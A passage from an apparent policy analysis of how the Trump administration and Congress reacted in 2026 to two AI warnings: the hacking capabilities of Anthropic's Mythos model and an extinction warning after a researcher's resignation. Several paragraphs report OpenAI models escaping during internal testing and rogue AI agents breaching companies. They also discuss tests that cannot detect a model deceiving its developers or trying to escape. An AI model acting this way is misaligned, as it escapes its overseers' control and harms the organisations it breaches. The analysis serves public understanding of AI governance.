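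Colleagues quickly supported him. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the odds and wrote that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano also backed the warning. He had been head of safety at CAISI, the office that Lutnick renamed.

The first reactions in Congress crossed party lines. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg found no similar response to any of the four earlier resignations or mass statements he examined.

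The executive branch was less receptive. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". When reporters asked Trump on September 10 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the race (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He put the American lead over China at about a year. The European Commission was calling for global rules, and Trump was preparing to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping later that month.

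By September 14, Dario Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to slow down. That day, Trump posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, likening it to the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, and described the warnings as a "sick conspiracy". He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel".

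Trump repeated the message that day by phone to a technology conference in Los Angeles. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the call on stage, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought Trump was adding his own grievances to a claim that Sacks and other allies were already making, that someone had manufactured the alarm. The week before, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election.

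Trump's cabinet disagreed about regulation. Wiles and Bessent were open to it and Lutnick was against it, according to reporting in The Atlantic summarised in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Much the same people had argued over the testing order. Vance sided with the president and questioned why AI companies suddenly wanted the government to rein them in.

One of the proposals in Congress that month was to pause advanced AI until a new regulator set rules. In November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were still proposing limits of their own.

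### Other differences between the two warnings

The two cases differ in several ways besides the danger described, so they do not prove that this administration responds to security warnings but not to extinction warnings.

| | Hacking warning | Extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A model that officials could test and use | A forecast by people who build AI, with some smaller incidents behind it |
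| Main speakers | Anthropic, with support from officials | A departing Anthropic researcher, his colleagues and Amodei |
| Demand | Voluntary tests before release | Slower development, or a pause |
| Time until the midterm elections | Five months when Trump signed the order | Eight weeks when Coxon resigned |
| Trump's response | Refused, then signed a weaker version | Denied the danger |

The difference in what the two warnings asked for could by itself explain why Trump acted on one and not the other. Both times, he objected that the proposal could make America lose its lead over China. If that lead is a year, as he says, a six-month pause that China didn't join would halve it. A 30-day review would use up at most a twelfth of it, and probably much less, because a company can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one. Someone who cared only about the lead would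 reject the pause and might accept the review, whether the danger was hacking or extinction.

This also explains why he cancelled the 90-day version. Although it was a security measure, he thought it would slow American companies down. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a slowdown that China joined, because America's lead would stay about the same.

But Trump could have opposed a pause and still called extinction a serious risk, as many AI researchers do. The difference in evidence explains his disbelief better than his dislike of a pause does. Mythos had already found the flaw in OpenBSD, while nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance, and forecasters give enormously different odds of it.

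The administration's record supports this explanation. Experts had warned for years that AI would help hackers, and Lutnick listed this among the "demonstrable risks" in June 2025. At that point the administration was content with voluntary agreements and a smaller role for government. It began to consider reviewing models before release only after Mythos. The framing was about security both before and after Mythos, so the new evidence must account for much of the change.

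If a warning about hacking did well in Washington partly because anyone with the model could check it, campaigners cannot get the same response just by changing their words. A warning about an AI takeover is still only a forecast, even if they call it a "national security threat."

Who gave the warnings explains the different responses less well, because Anthropic was at the centre of both warnings and was in a dispute with the government throughout. Its support inside the government did change. In the spring, Bessent and the national cyber director wanted to act, and the NSA had its own use for the model. In September, the Pentagon's public response was scornful. By then Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave critics another reason to be suspicious of it, though not of Coxon.

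The election could explain the tone. Anger about data centers was already hurting some Republicans by September, and Trump had tied himself closely to the AI boom. His claim that Democrats were behind the panic makes more sense as a campaign message than as a description of events, since Cruz is a Republican and, a month earlier, none of the possible Democratic presidential candidates Axios asked had endorsed a halt to AI development.

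All of these differences favoured the security warning, so the contrast would probably have appeared even if the framing had no effect. Still, calling AI a threat to humanity may have made it easier for Trump to present the warnings as another elite scare, and he would have found it harder to call hacking a hoax while the NSA was using Mythos. But he could have accused the same people of exaggerating the hacking threat to win regulations, which is close to what Lutnick had said in 2025.

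The incidents in the summer of 2026 come closest to separating the effect of the framing from the effect of the evidence. People who fear extinction saw the escape of OpenAI's models as an early case of AI getting out of human control, while officials seem to have treated the same escape as a hacking problem. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed its testing plan weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described further safety measures that officials were discussing with the industry in secret.

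So the administration did respond when there was evidence of AI acting on its own, at least while it could treat the matter as a security issue. This helps the case for security framing a little. But Trump had ordered the plan in June, before the escapes, with a deadline of August 1, so it would have come out around then anyway.

### What the early alarm in Congress suggests

Cruz sounded frightened by the warning, though as an opponent of AI regulation he should have been among the first to reject it if extinction talk reliably put politicians off. The warning was as blunt as such warnings get, with a deadline and no mention of jobs or children. Politicians from both parties reacted sympathetically before the president had settled on his line of attack.

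The message was the same on September 9 as on September 14, but the response became much more partisan in between. The difference was that a president had told his supporters that the other party had invented the danger. This counts against the explanation that the message caused the backlash. Partial or mild disagreements usually become partisan in this way, and it can happen to any message.

The change in Trump's own answers suggests the same thing. On September 10 he said only that he had no concerns about extinction. Four days later, he talked about conspiracies and attacked the executives who wanted restraint. A call for slower development from the head of a leading company may have provoked him more than the forecast of extinction did, but this is only a guess, because his allies had also had four more days to talk to him.

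The alarm in Congress is easy to overstate. A senator can call a risk "scary as hell" without committing to any policy, and Cruz could be frightened of AI and still vote against every bill to restrict it. Sanders already wanted a halt before Coxon resigned. Two senators are also a very small sample, and accounts of that week naturally focus on the politicians who said something striking.

The message may also have contributed to the backlash indirectly, through the publicity it attracted. Coxon's post reached far more people than Sharma's, which gave Trump a reason to respond. If an extinction warning gets more attention than a milder one, it will attract more opponents as well as more supporters.

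### What security framing cost

The security argument gave government experts a way to examine dangerous models before their release. This helped people who worry about AI catastrophe, but the argument also had several drawbacks for them.

The tests' most obvious weakness is that they are voluntary. A company that fears a bad result can skip them, and the order gives the government no power to stop a release. OpenAI said it would comply, and companies that want federal contracts have reason to stay on good terms with the government. The risk comes from the developer that cares least about federal contracts or good relations with the government. Sacks and Cooksey both thought the voluntary system could become mandatory, an outcome they fear but many safety advocates want.

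The tests are also narrow. The order requires agencies to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" but doesn't address whether a model would deceive its developers or try to escape their control. The tests are relevant to a takeover, since hacking skill would help an escaped model. But they can't distinguish a model that is very good at hacking and reliably does what it is told from an equally skilled one that doesn't.

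The timing leaves another gap. The 30 days come before a developer shares a model with outside partners, so a model that escapes during the company's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July, may do so before any official has seen it. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted by Transformer, noted that Anthropic was using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

Secrecy makes all of this hard to judge. The White House announced on August 3 that the testing plan was finished but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The plan was still unpublished in September (CBS News (2026), in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Governments have good reason to hide the details of a hacking test, since attackers could learn from them and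 developers could train models to get a particular score, but that doesn't justify hiding which companies take part. Ball, who opposes the order because he expects it to lead to licensing, called the secrecy "egregious", and members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

California's SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans, so journalists, researchers and rivals can point out when a company doesn't follow its own plan, but under the federal system, outsiders have to trust the company and the NSA.

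Without public rules, officials can also treat companies unequally. In the spring the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but it did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but no one could check because there was no published standard.

A government that sees AI as a security matter may also use that reasoning against the people who raised the alarm. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted the government's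 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, so judges disagree about how far this power goes.

The largest drawback of security warnings is probably that they encourage a race with China. If AI is a weapon, each country wants the best one, and the more dangerous a model is, the more a government wants to have it first. Transformer reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking, so the ability that had alarmed officials was also useful to them. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration defines American primacy in AI as a security need, it can oppose any slowdown as dangerous.

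Anthropic had used the same argument when it announced Mythos in April, writing that the model's hacking skills were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In September its chief executive asked companies to slow down, and Trump replied that a slowdown would squander the lead. Slowing down is compatible with keeping a lead if the leading countries slow down together, or if the lead is long enough to give up some of it for safety. But both conditions are harder to explain than the need to stay ahead, which officials who had accepted the security argument had already heard from Anthropic.
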